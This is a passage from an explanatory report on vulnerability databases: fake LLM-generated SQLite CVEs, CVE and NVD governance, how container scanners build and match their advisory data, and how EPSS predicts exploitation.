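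Product names have received less attention. Dixit and colleagues did not try to predict them, nor did most of the earlier studies they cite. OpenCVE, a vulnerability-monitoring service, uses AI to extract vendor and product names from records and has people curate the results. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI enrichment tool that NIST is developing. In September, NIST also held a webinar on using AI agents for enrichment (*ITL AI Webinar* (2026)). Accuracy on product names would be worth measuring because analysts spend most of their time on them and a mistake can hide a flaw from a scanner.

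### Fifty-four flaws that did not exist

In late July 2026, dozens of new CVE records appeared for SQLite, the database engine in which Big Sleep made its first find. They linked to advisories in a newly created GitHub repository, which also covered two other projects. The security company JFrog investigated, and Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that 54 of the 55 advisories described invented flaws and the other described a real bug with unverified details.

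JFrog compared six of the SQLite advisories with the source code and ran each one's proof of concept on a copy of SQLite built with a sanitizer. None of the proofs of concept caused a crash. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, well after the version it named. Another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in a release that had not changed the relevant file. This is strong evidence that the flaws were invented. The evidence that a language model invented them is weaker because it rests partly on an AI-text detector, though made-up functions and line numbers are a typical mistake of such models.

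The records got through because nobody had to reproduce the flaws. Anyone can request an identifier through MITRE's public form and suggest a severity score. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other CNAs that number flaws in other people's code work on the "honor system" because they often lack the money or the software to check a claim. SQLite's developers would probably have spotted the missing function quickly if MITRE had asked them, but the project's lead developer, Hipp (2026), says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted them.

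Other organisations then made the records look more credible. The NVD and CISA's enrichment programme both rated flaws in the batch as critical. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave one of them a severity score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later, although the flaw did not exist. A company whose tools open tickets based on these scores would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

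Berger blames the NVD's backlog, saying that NIST's analysts used to validate records and that this check broke down in February 2024. This explanation is doubtful because the analysts work from public information, and similar records had passed before the backlog began. In 2023 the PostgreSQL project had to dispute a supposed flaw with a score of 9.8, as Tech Newsday's *Bogus security reports plague open-source projects* (2023) describes. The SQLite records also received severity scores quickly, and faster enrichment would only have spread the false information sooner.

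Security analysts began writing to Hipp on 29 July. SUSE, another Linux company, told him that it had run many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. By the evening of 31 July, MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch. Hipp credits pressure from outside the project for the rejection, and complains that MITRE demands far more evidence to remove a record than to publish one.

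The clearest harm was the time that analysts and maintainers spent on the records. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, considers AI agents the systems most likely to be fooled. Berger warns that an agent told to repair such a flaw might change working code to fix a nonexistent problem. This is plausible, but Berger gives no example of it happening.

A simple automatic check would catch some invented records. At the CVE Program's forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool that tests whether the files and functions in a report exist in the project. Such a check could have caught the three of JFrog's six cases that cited functions or lines missing from the named version. The other three mostly misdescribed code that did exist, so somebody would have had to read the code to catch them. Participants at the forum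 said that obvious fakes were giving way to polished reports that are still wrong.

SQLite could control its own records by becoming a CNA, but Hipp looked at the procedure and decided against it because he already had enough process to deal with.

### Who should run the system

NIST asked for outside advice on 12 August. Its request contains 30 questions on how to modernise the NVD and use AI in it (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). Some are about whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). Comments closed on 13 October. NIST is also revising the CPE specifications, which may matter more than any new scoring tool because product names are the main bottleneck.

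CISA followed on 22 September with a paper on what it calls a "quality era", covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that, for content, CISA suggests measuring how many records meet set criteria and how often they need correcting after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. Counting corrections could be misleading on its own, because rejecting the SQLite batch would make the programme look worse, while an invented record that nobody noticed would not be counted.

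CISA also wants more organisations to add data directly to CVE records, as it already does. This would spread the work only if the organisations coordinate. NIST and CISA ran separate enrichment programmes with the same contractor, and the Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and December 2025 in which both did the same task for the same flaw. Until March 2025, NIST would not use CISA's data because its system could not show where the data came from.

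The sharpest disagreement is over who should run the CVE Program. It nearly lost its federal funding in 2025, which led some of its supporters to set up an independent CVE Foundation. CISA argues that it should run the programme itself, because private bodies would have conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a catalogue that several countries would fund and govern, and that would be more open than the present programme. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, the institute's response to NIST's request, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek also look beyond the NVD and call for four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

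Both positions would keep a single shared list, so they differ less than they seem to. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would also keep one. Its head of vulnerability services, Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, told Help Net Security that such a service should not depend on a "single point of failure". ENISA is taking on a senior role in the CVE Program while building European services, and the EU's own vulnerability database uses CVE identifiers.

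GCVE (2026), a decentralised alternative to CVE, takes NIST's cutback as proof that one central body can no longer enrich every entry, and offers automatic enrichment from many sources. This would protect users if the US government withdrew its funding. But if several systems number flaws independently, somebody has to work out which entries describe the same flaw, which is the problem CVE was created to solve. Commercial providers such as VulnCheck are also supplying enrichment that NIST no longer provides (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck's Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment*). The US government also plans an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said its promises are overblown.

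Changing who runs the list would not by itself keep invented flaws out. The surest way to keep them out is to reproduce every flaw before publishing its record. With about 17,000 records a month, that would take far more staff than most CNAs have, and it would delay warnings about real flaws. Asking the software's developers to confirm each flaw first would take less work, but many of them are volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

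## How vulnerability databases for cloud-native applications are built

A scanner can report a flaw in a container image only if its database lists the flaw under a software name and version that match something in the image. The NVD now names the affected products for only some new records, so scanners rely heavily on lists that Linux distributions, code-hosting sites and programming-language communities keep for their own users. Building a scanner's database means combining these lists, which often conflict. The developers of Trivy and Grype, two popular open-source scanners, and of OSV, a public vulnerability database that Google runs, have documented how they do this.

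### One component, several names

Suppose the image for the shop's photo service starts from Debian, a version of Linux. Debian's maintainers supply the basic programs as packages, each with a Debian name and version number. The shop's developers add some Python libraries, which have names and versions from the Python community's index. They also add a small Go program. A Go program is a single compiled file containing the code of every library it uses, including parts of Go's standard library. The image therefore holds three kinds of software with three naming schemes, and three groups publish advisories about them.

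Even a single component can have several names. runc is the program that starts containers in Docker, Kubernetes and similar systems. On 13 June 2026 its maintainers announced CVE-2026-41579, a minor flaw that let a malicious image make limited changes to files on the machine running it. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) lists the fixed versions as 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3, where "rc" means release candidate, a test version released before the final one.

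Several public lists now include this flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) is the official record. OSV's *GO-2026-5761* (2026) is a copy of the Go database's entry, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) combines the official record with data from the NVD. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* page and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) page track the flaw in each Linux distribution's own packages.

| List | Name for runc | Versions affected |
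|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | vendor "opencontainers", product "runc" | before 1.3.6; 1.4.0-rc.1 to 1.4.3; 1.5.0-rc.1 to 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| Go database, copied by OSV | the path of its source code on GitHub | before 1.3.6; 1.4.0 to 1.4.3; 1.5.0-rc.1 to 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| CVE record, converted by OSV | vendor "linuxfoundation", product "runc" | before 1.3.6; 1.4.0 to 1.4.3 |
| Debian | runc | packages of 1.1.5 and 1.1.15 |
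| Ubuntu | runc, runc-app and runc-stable | mostly "Needs evaluation" |

Each range stops just before the fixed version at its end. No two lists in the table give the same versions.

### Collecting and converting the advisories

Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning* documentation lists separate feeds for about twenty operating systems. Trivy uses GitHub's advisories for Python libraries, advisories from both GitHub and the Go database for Go libraries, and the project's official feed for Kubernetes itself. Grype, which the company Anchore develops, uses a similar set. Anchore's *Data sources* page describes the NVD as a supplement to the more specialised feeds.

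People still do much of the work behind these feeds. GitHub's staff, for example, review advisories before scanners use them. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, the company published 4,101 reviewed advisories in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The total fell because GitHub reviewed far fewer old vulnerabilities that year, even though its reviews of newly reported ones rose by 19%.

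Using several feeds also reduces delays. GitLab's entry, *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), is dated 22 June, nine days after runc's maintainers announced the flaw. The CVE record followed on 1 July and the Go database's entry on 7 July. A scanner that used only the CVE list would have missed the flaw for more than two weeks after the announcement.

Databases then convert everything to a common format. Many use OSV, in which each entry is a small structured file. *Open Source Vulnerability format* includes fields for an identifier, other names for the same flaw, a severity score and the affected packages. Each package has one or more version ranges, written as a series of events. The Go database's entry for runc reads "introduced 0, fixed 1.3.6, introduced 1.4.0, fixed 1.4.3", and so on. The 0 means that every version before the first fix counts as affected. Many ranges start at 0 because maintainers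 know which version they fixed, but finding out when the flaw was introduced takes extra work.

OpenSSF's *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* reports 44,000 advisories from 18 sources in the format's early years. By November 2026, OSV's *Vulnerability Database* held 2,642,475 entries from more than 40 sources. There are many more entries than known flaws because one flaw can have an entry for each product it affects. Chainguard, a company that sells container images, supplied 1,304,794 of the entries, nearly half. Docker Scout's page for the runc flaw, *CVE-2026-41579*, shows 20 advisories from one image supplier, MinimOS.

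The OSV team converts some feeds from other formats, including Debian's and Alpine's, according to OSV's *Data sources* page. CVE records were harder because OSV used to wait for the NVD to add product names. In August, Lowe (2026) announced in *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* that OSV now reads the CVE list directly, so it can publish an entry as soon as a CNA supplies the versions or a link to the fix. OSV still leaves out closed-source software and any flaw it cannot trace to a public code repository and identifiable versions.

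### Names, ranges and duplicates

A package URL is a short text that identifies a package by its type and name, often with a version. Red Hat's runc package is "pkg:rpm/redhat/runc". A scanner can construct this text from what it finds in an image and match it to advisories that use the same text. The NVD's CPE names are harder to match because they start with a vendor, and a package file often doesn't identify one. A scanner that guessed "opencontainers" as runc's vendor would not match the NVD's "linuxfoundation". Grype guesses CPE names from a package's details only as a fallback. Anchore's *Grype* documentation describes this kind of search as broader and less precise.

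Version ranges cause subtler mistakes. The CVE record marks runc 1.4.0-rc.1 as affected. In version order, this release comes after 1.3.6 but before 1.4.0, so it falls between the Go database's first two ranges. A scanner that uses those ranges would treat it as safe.

OSV took the version ranges in its converted record from the NVD's product entry, so they omit the 1.5.0 release candidates that the CVE record includes. The omission remained when OSV last updated the record, eleven days after Lowe announced the direct use of CVE records. The record also lists 12 affected releases individually, but none are from the 1.1 series, which Debian's stable releases still use and Debian marks as vulnerable.

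These gaps probably affect few people, since most organisations don't run release candidates and a scanner checking a Debian package would use Debian's list. But the runc record is an easy case, because the maintainers published exact fixed versions and a CNA entered them in the right fields. Less information is available for many other records.

The builders must also recognise when several entries describe the same flaw. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) describes three ways to link entries. An "alias" is another identifier for the same flaw with the same consequences. The "upstream" field links a distribution's advisory to the original CVE record it addresses. "Related" covers looser connections. OSV lists GitHub's and Go's entries as aliases of the runc record, and eleven advisories from SUSE's distributions as related to it.

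Distributions need their own entries because they often change the software they package, so a flaw may affect their version differently or need a different fix. OSV's scanner therefore shows the distribution's advisory and groups the original CVE records under it. Without this grouping, a user could get three alerts for one flaw.

Grype's developers build a new vulnerability database every day, according to Anchore's *Grype DB* documentation. They test it by scanning a set of packages and comparing the results with those from the previous release, using matches that people have labelled as right or wrong. They publish the new database only if it passes.

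### Matching runc to an image

Suppose one of the shop's images contains a Go program that includes code from runc 1.3.5. Grype first uses a companion tool, Syft, to make a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in the image. Syft reads the list of libraries stored inside the compiled program and finds runc 1.3.5 there.

Grype identifies this as a Go library and searches its Go entries. It finds one for runc and compares the versions. Since 1.3.5 is below 1.3.6, the flaw is a match. Grype then checks whether the database marks that version as unaffected, removes duplicates, applies any exceptions the shop has set and reports the remaining matches.

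If the image contained Debian's runc package instead, Grype would search Debian's entries and compare versions by Debian's rules. It would look up both the installed package's name and its source package's name, since Debian often builds several packages from one source. Debian lists version 1.1.15+ds1-2 as vulnerable and 1.3.6+ds1-1 as fixed.

Scanning the shop's images would usually miss the copy of runc that matters most, because runc normally runs on the machine that starts the containers, outside any image. The shop needs to scan that machine too. Conversely, a Go program may include some of runc's code without using it to start a container.

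The severity a user sees also depends on the source. The CVE record scores the runc flaw 3.3, which is low, but Docker Scout shows GitHub's score of 4.8, which is medium, and no rating from Debian or Alpine. Trivy puts the distribution's rating ahead of the NVD's because a flaw's danger can depend on how the distribution built the software. For example, it shows CVE-2023-0464 as low on Red Hat's systems, although the NVD rates it high.

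### How often scanners disagree

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran Trivy, Grype and OSV's scanner on 52,895 images from Docker Hub, the largest public collection of container images. They chose the images that people download most, either directly or as part of other images. The scanners reported 80.7 million distinct findings, each a particular flaw in a particular package in an image. Only 2.7% of these findings appeared in all three scanners' results, and 66.8% appeared in the results of just one.

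Some of this disagreement may not be real. If one scanner reports a GitHub identifier and another the CVE identifier for the same flaw, a simple comparison counts two findings, and the paper does not describe merging such identifiers. Trivy also failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because many copies were competing for the same stored data. But these failures alone can't explain the low overlap. Even if all the agreement came from the four fifths of images where Trivy worked, the three-way overlap there would probably be only 3% or 4%.

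*Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, found more agreement between the two leading scanners, Trivy and Grype. It compared seven tools on 48 images and measured overlap as the number of findings two tools shared, divided by the number that either tool reported. Trivy and Grype overlapped by 69.4%, the highest figure for any pair. The totals ranged from 191 findings for one tool to 18,680 for another. Tools that used similar databases gave similar results, so the choice of database was the best explanation for the differences. Restricting the comparison to one type of identifier made little difference, which suggests that different names for the same flaw are not the main cause of the disagreement.

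Kapelinski and colleagues' figures imply that Trivy and Grype overlapped by at most about 41%. They conclude that an organisation using a single scanner misses about a third of the vulnerabilities, but that would be true only if every finding were correct, and many are not. They advise running two scanners with different databases, which should catch more flaws but will also produce more false alarms.

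How a scanner treats a single package can greatly change the number of vulnerabilities it reports. In *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020), one scanner reported 4,453 vulnerabilities that two others missed. All but ten were in linux-libc-dev, a package of files needed to compile other programs. One of the other scanners ignored this package, and the second checked it only on Debian. The scanners therefore differed mainly in whether they reported that package, which is little evidence of which one was better at finding flaws in the rest of the image.

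### Four kinds of mistake

Backporting causes many false alarms. A distribution often takes the fix from a new version of a program and applies it to the old version its users have, so that nothing else changes. In an example from Trivy's documentation, the developers of the Python library requests fixed CVE-2023-32681 in version 2.31.0, but Red Hat added the fix to its own package of version 2.20.0. A scanner that compared version numbers with the Python community's advisory would wrongly report Red Hat's package as vulnerable. Trivy avoids this by using only a distribution's own advisories for the packages it supplies.

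According to Trivy's documentation, this rule causes Trivy to miss a flaw if the distribution publishes its advisory late or not at all. By default, Trivy also skips packages it recognises as coming from outside suppliers, because the distribution's advisories don't cover them. Users can switch to a "comprehensive" mode that also consults the original developers' advisories. This mode finds more flaws but raises more false alarms, the usual trade-off between recall and precision.

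Bundled code is a second problem, because a compiled program can be vulnerable through a library inside it even when its own code has no flaw. OSV's *CLSA-2026-1777306907* (2026) records that one company fixed such a flaw in runc 1.2.5 by rebuilding it with a newer version of Go. OSV's *RHSA-2026:12031* links the same flaw, CVE-2026-25679, to an update of Red Hat's runc 1.2.9. A scanner that checks only runc's original version number cannot distinguish the old build from the repaired one.

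Scanners also flag programs that contain a vulnerable library but are not affected by its flaw. OSV's *CGA-2m87-v4mv-3rgj* concerns a match between a flaw in Go's standard library and a version of runc that Chainguard packages. Chainguard judged the match to be a false positive in May 2026 and recorded this in a form that scanners can read.

A scanner can also match the right package name but the wrong version. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 public SBOMs, checked 4,273 matches that a tool had made by package name. OSV's data for the exact versions confirmed 2,813 of them, refuted 804 (19%), and left 656 unresolved. This is a good reason to compare exact versions, but the check depends on OSV's version ranges, which can also be wrong.

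Finally, a record may be missing or unfinished. When Ubuntu published its page on the runc flaw, it marked most of its packages "Needs evaluation". Whether a scanner reports such a package depends on how its developers interpret an unknown status, so two scanners with the same data could give different results.

### Narrowing the list to code that can run

Even a correct list of vulnerabilities is usually too long to act on. Kapelinski and colleagues found a critical vulnerability in 93.4% of the images they scanned. Images also inherit flaws from the images they build on. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, affected 23,013 images directly and more than 1.1 million others that included their layers. Updating helps a lot. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

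Most of these flaws may be in code that the application never runs, like the picture library in the shop's invoice service. For *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) made accurate SBOMs for 2,414 open-source projects and ran Trivy and Grype on them. They checked a small sample of the alerts by hand and classed 92.0% as false positives, mainly because the application could not reach the flawed code. They counted an alert as false even if the library contained the flaw, so the figure does not measure how often the databases were wrong.

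Call analysis, which traces which functions can call which others, then removed 61.9% of the false alarms. If eight of 100 alerts were real, about 35 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 8% to about 19%, provided the analysis removed no real flaws. Developers would save a lot of time but would still have to dismiss about four out of five alerts.

Call analysis depends on knowing which function contains the flaw, and Zhou and colleagues found that the NVD and GitHub often don't record this in a usable form. The Go database, whose format extends the OSV format, is an exception because many of its entries name the affected functions. Go's own tool, govulncheck, follows every call it can identify from a program's entry points. It puts a flaw at the top of its report only if a chain of these calls leads to an affected function, and it shows the chain so that the user can check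 it.

govulncheck can't follow calls that a program chooses only while running through a feature called reflection, so it can miss a reachable flaw. It can also include calls that never happen. If it has only the compiled file, it checks whether the affected function is present but can't trace the calls to it. The runc flaw shows another limit. The CVE record's description names two affected functions, but the Go database's entry, as OSV displays it, names none. govulncheck therefore can't narrow this flaw to the programs that call those two functions.

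SBOMs are poor evidence for reachability. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) tested several popular SBOM tools and scanners on a well-known flaw in the Java library Log4j. The tools could identify the library, but none could show whether an application called the flawed function. An SBOM may also record that one library uses another, but according to *No Edges, No Verdict*, a missing link often means only that the tool failed to record it. The paper recommends treating a component with a missing link as "unknown" instead of "unreachable". In a system that multiplies a flaw's score by its reachability, this would change the factor from zero to 0.5, so the flaw would stay on the list.

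*CAPE* (2026) uses a less careful method. It first removes test files, which use almost everything and would make every component look reachable. It then searches for a path from the application's starting points to each flawed component, and if it finds none, it classes the component as not exploitable. That conclusion is safe only if the map of calls is complete, which is rare for languages such as Python, where a program can decide what to call while running.

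### VEX and runtime evidence

A software supplier sometimes knows that a flaw can't affect its product. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets the supplier say so in a file that scanners can read. A VEX statement identifies a product and a vulnerability, and gives a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should give a reason, for instance that the vulnerable code can never run.

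VEX would suit the runc flaw well. Sarai explains that nobody can exploit it under Docker, because Docker adds a protective layer to each container. Podman and containerd, which also use runc, do not add this layer. A supplier of Docker could therefore publish a "not affected" statement, while a supplier of Podman would have to publish "affected" for the same version of runc. Many Kubernetes clusters use containerd, so their operators could not rely on Docker's statement. Most of this information is in the CVE record's description, but the record has no separate field for it, so a scanner that reads only the structured fields would raise the same alert for all three tools.

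Grype and Trivy can use VEX statements to hide alerts. In Trivy's *Filtering* diagram, VEX comes last, after the user's own rules. A wrong statement could therefore hide a serious flaw from everyone who trusts the supplier. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates a verdict, and the supplier still has to do the analysis. A volunteer who maintains a library can't realistically write a statement for every product that includes it.

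Organisations can also monitor which libraries each container loads as it runs. If a monitoring program on the shop's servers never records the invoice service loading the picture library during weeks of normal use, the library's alert for that service can probably wait. But any monitoring period can miss rare uses, such as preparing yearly accounts or opening an unusual file from a customer, which is just what an attacker would send. Monitoring can therefore show conclusively that code has run, but it gives much weaker evidence that code never runs.

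### What learned systems can add

Machine learning is most useful where the missing information already exists in another form, as with severity scores. The small language model that Dixit and colleagues trained, described in the previous section, may be accurate enough to help decide which unscored flaws a person should review first, but not to block a release automatically.

Package names are closer to what scanners need. *VulLibGen* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to name the affected package from a description of the flaw. It named the correct package about 81% of the time across four programming languages, compared with 72% for the best earlier method. The team also submitted 60 of its answers to GitHub's advisory database, which accepted 34. One wrong name in five is too many to publish without review, because each wrong name hides a flaw in one package and may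 raise false alarms about another.

Finding the commit that fixed a flaw would help too, since OSV can use it to work out the affected versions. *PatchFinder* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a CVE description with a project's commits and ranks the most likely fixes. The right commit was among the top ten about 81% of the time. The team sent 533 of its results to CNAs, which confirmed 482. A ranked list is useful even though the model is imperfect, because a person can check ten commits much faster than a project's whole history.

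The fixing commit also helps to identify the flawed function, but not always reliably, because one commit often changes several functions. The two simple rules that Ding and colleagues used to label PrimeVul were right roughly nine times in ten without machine learning, so a model would have to be more accurate than that to be worth using on the same cases. A model might help most with the commits that the rules exclude.

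A model could easily copy the two function names from the runc record's description into the field that reachability tools need. But the description also contains errors. Its list of affected versions is confused, with 1.5.0-rc.1 appearing twice, and it gives 1.5.0 as a fixed version where the maintainers' announcement gives 1.5.0-rc.3. A model that gave priority to the description over the structured fields would make the record worse.

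Some vendors offer "predictive" or early-warning databases, which they say list flaws before the public databases do. Aikido, a security company, has run one called Intel since late 2024. It uses language models to search release notes for security fixes that nobody has announced as such, and the company's engineers review the results. This could work, because developers sometimes fix flaws without disclosing them. Aikido publishes the entries, so anyone can compare one with the code. Counting the entries that later received a CVE would not measure the system's precision, since many real flaws never get one. Measuring its recall would take a set of known undisclosed fixes that the vendor had not seen, because the published entries omit the fixes that the system missed. Until somebody runs such a test, vendors' claims that these databases are more complete than public ones will be unverified.

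### Flaws in the cloud provider's own services

All these databases are designed for software that a customer can install and update. The shop probably also rents services that its cloud provider runs, such as a database or photo storage. If one of these services has a flaw, the provider fixes it for every customer at once. The shop has no package to scan or version number to compare, and often there is no CVE record either.

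Customers may need to know about a flaw in a cloud service even after the provider has fixed it. In August 2021 researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service, that could expose the keys to other customers' data. Microsoft disabled the faulty feature within two days, but any key already copied would still work, so Microsoft told more than 30% of the service's customers to replace their keys. The flaw received no CVE identifier, so customers would not have learned of it from CVE alerts.

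The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, a community list, fills part of this gap. Wiz's researchers and other volunteers launched it in 2022, building on a list that the security researcher Scott Piper had kept. An entry can record which service was affected, how long the flaw was exploitable, whether anyone is known to have exploited it and what customers should do. Wiz sells cloud security and finds many of these flaws itself, so the database may include more of the kinds of flaw that Wiz's researchers look for.

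Cloud providers have since begun to use the CVE list more. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November. The CVE Program has a label for flaws that exist only in a hosted service, so scanners can ignore these records while customers can still search for them. Less severe flaws can still go unrecorded, as can any that a provider finds and fixes without telling anyone. Outsiders cannot count these because they cannot inspect the provider's code or compare its old and new versions.

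## Predicting which vulnerabilities will be exploited

Most organisations fix only 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, according to research cited in *The EPSS Model* by FIRST, an incident-response association, while attackers use only about 5% of known vulnerabilities. Mell and Spring (2025) note in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that this capacity would be enough if organisations could tell which 5% to fix. FIRST's free Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to predict from data which vulnerabilities attackers will use. By January 2025, 111 security products used its scores.

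### How EPSS works

An EPSS score is the probability that somebody will observe at least one attempt to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Attempts anywhere in the world count, so a score of 0.02 for the thumbnail library's flaw would not mean that the online shop has a 2% chance of being attacked.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) trained version 3 on attack records from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. These organisations run sensors and honeypots around the world. Most of the sensors look for signatures, patterns that identify known attacks. From July 2016 to December 2022 they recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 vulnerabilities, 6.4% of all those published. For each vulnerability and each day, the label is 1 if any source recorded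 an attempt and 0 otherwise.

Version 3 uses 1,477 inputs for each vulnerability, including its age, vendor, weakness type and CVSS components, common phrases in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is public. Public exploit code had more influence on the scores than any other group of inputs. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE record.

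The model is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts vulnerabilities with a series of simple questions, such as whether exploit code is public, and raises or lowers the estimate based on the answers. A program called XGBoost builds the trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse.

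FIRST calculates new scores every day from fresh inputs, but the model changes only when the team retrains it, normally on the past 12 months of data. FIRST promises at least two updates a year in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Suppose the thumbnail flaw has a score of 0.01 when its record appears in June. In July somebody publishes exploit code, and the score rises to 0.15. In August an attacker tries to exploit the flaw on a honeypot. That attempt doesn't change the score, because the model uses recent attacks only as training labels. The score may change if CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue, because KEV listings are an input.

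FIRST gives two reasons for leaving recent attacks out of the model's inputs. The companies that supply the attack data also sell it, and a score that jumped after every attack would reveal some of that data. The model would also learn to score every vulnerability without a recorded attack very low, even though the sensors may have missed an attack.

### Efficiency and coverage

The developers of EPSS call precision "efficiency" and recall "coverage". Suppose attackers exploit 60 of 1,000 CVEs in a month. A rule flags 100 of the 1,000 for fixing, including 36 of the 60 exploited ones. Its efficiency is 36 out of 100, or 36%, and its coverage is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The developers also measure effort, the share of all CVEs that a rule flags, which is 10% here.

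Many organisations fix every vulnerability above a certain CVSS score. FIRST compared this approach with EPSS for October 2023, when sensors recorded attacks on 3,852 of the 139,473 CVEs that had a CVSS version 3 score.

| Rule | CVEs flagged | Exploited CVEs caught | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS 0.10 or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

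The CVSS rule was only a little better than picking CVEs at random, which would have had an efficiency of 2.8%. It caught 731 more exploited vulnerabilities than the EPSS rule but flagged about 76,000 more CVEs, or more than 100 for each additional exploited vulnerability. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) reported a similarly low efficiency of 5% to 7% for the same CVSS threshold.

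The EPSS threshold of 0.10 was arbitrary, and a lower one would have caught more exploited vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares CVSS and EPSS at thresholds where each catches about three quarters of exploited vulnerabilities. The CVSS rule flagged 50.7% of all CVEs, and the EPSS rule flagged 6%.

These tests probably make EPSS look better than it is, because the same sensors supply both its training labels and the correct answers for the tests. If the sensors miss a certain kind of attack, EPSS learns to give low scores to vulnerabilities exploited that way, and the tests count those scores as correct. However, EPSS's advantage over CVSS is too large for this bias to explain all of it.

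Fixing only the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue had an efficiency of 53.2% in December 2022 but a coverage of 5.9%. The low coverage is mainly due to the catalogue's small size. It held 866 entries, and the sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 vulnerabilities that month, so its coverage couldn't have been much above 11%.

### Five versions

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) proposed the first version of EPSS, which estimated how likely a vulnerability was to be exploited within a year of disclosure. It used only 16 inputs so that anyone could run it in a spreadsheet. Version 2 switched to decision trees. It also shortened the forecast to 30 days, because organisations mostly decide what to fix in the next round of patching. Version 5, the current one, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

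Jacobs and colleagues summarised performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines efficiency and coverage across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical Security, which now develops the model and sells support for it, appears to use the same measure.

| Version | Released | Result on December 2022 data | Result on May 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 0.300 | – |
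| 2 | 2022 | 0.429 | – |
| 3 | 2023 | 0.780 | – |
| 4 | 2025 | – | 0.514 |
| 5 | 2026 | – | 0.633 |

The table doesn't show that version 3 was better than version 5, because version 4 changed the labels by adding malware activity and attacks detected on individual computers. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, random guessing would have scored about 0.025 on the newer data. Versions 4 and 5 can be compared fairly, since both ranked the same vulnerabilities, and version 5 scored higher. But the announcement doesn't give version 5's efficiency or coverage at any threshold, which would be more useful for planning how much to patch.

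An organisation may also need to choose a new threshold when the EPSS version changes. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the results for versions 3 and 4 cross at a score of about 0.025, so the same threshold can mean more work under one version than under the other.

EPSS scores should also be calibrated, meaning that attackers try to exploit about 10% of the vulnerabilities with a score of 0.10. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where zero is perfect. Because most vulnerabilities see no attacks in a given month, even giving every vulnerability the average probability of about 4% would have scored roughly 0.04. Jacobs and colleagues also found that predicted and observed rates matched closely across the whole range, which is better evidence of calibration.

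### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

EPSS looks only at the next 30 days. Mell, then at NIST, and Spring, of CISA, wanted to estimate whether anyone had already observed an attack on a vulnerability. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), divides the time since a CVE's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score at the start of each. If that score is p, the chance of no observed attack in the window is 1 − p. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of no attack in any window:

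LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

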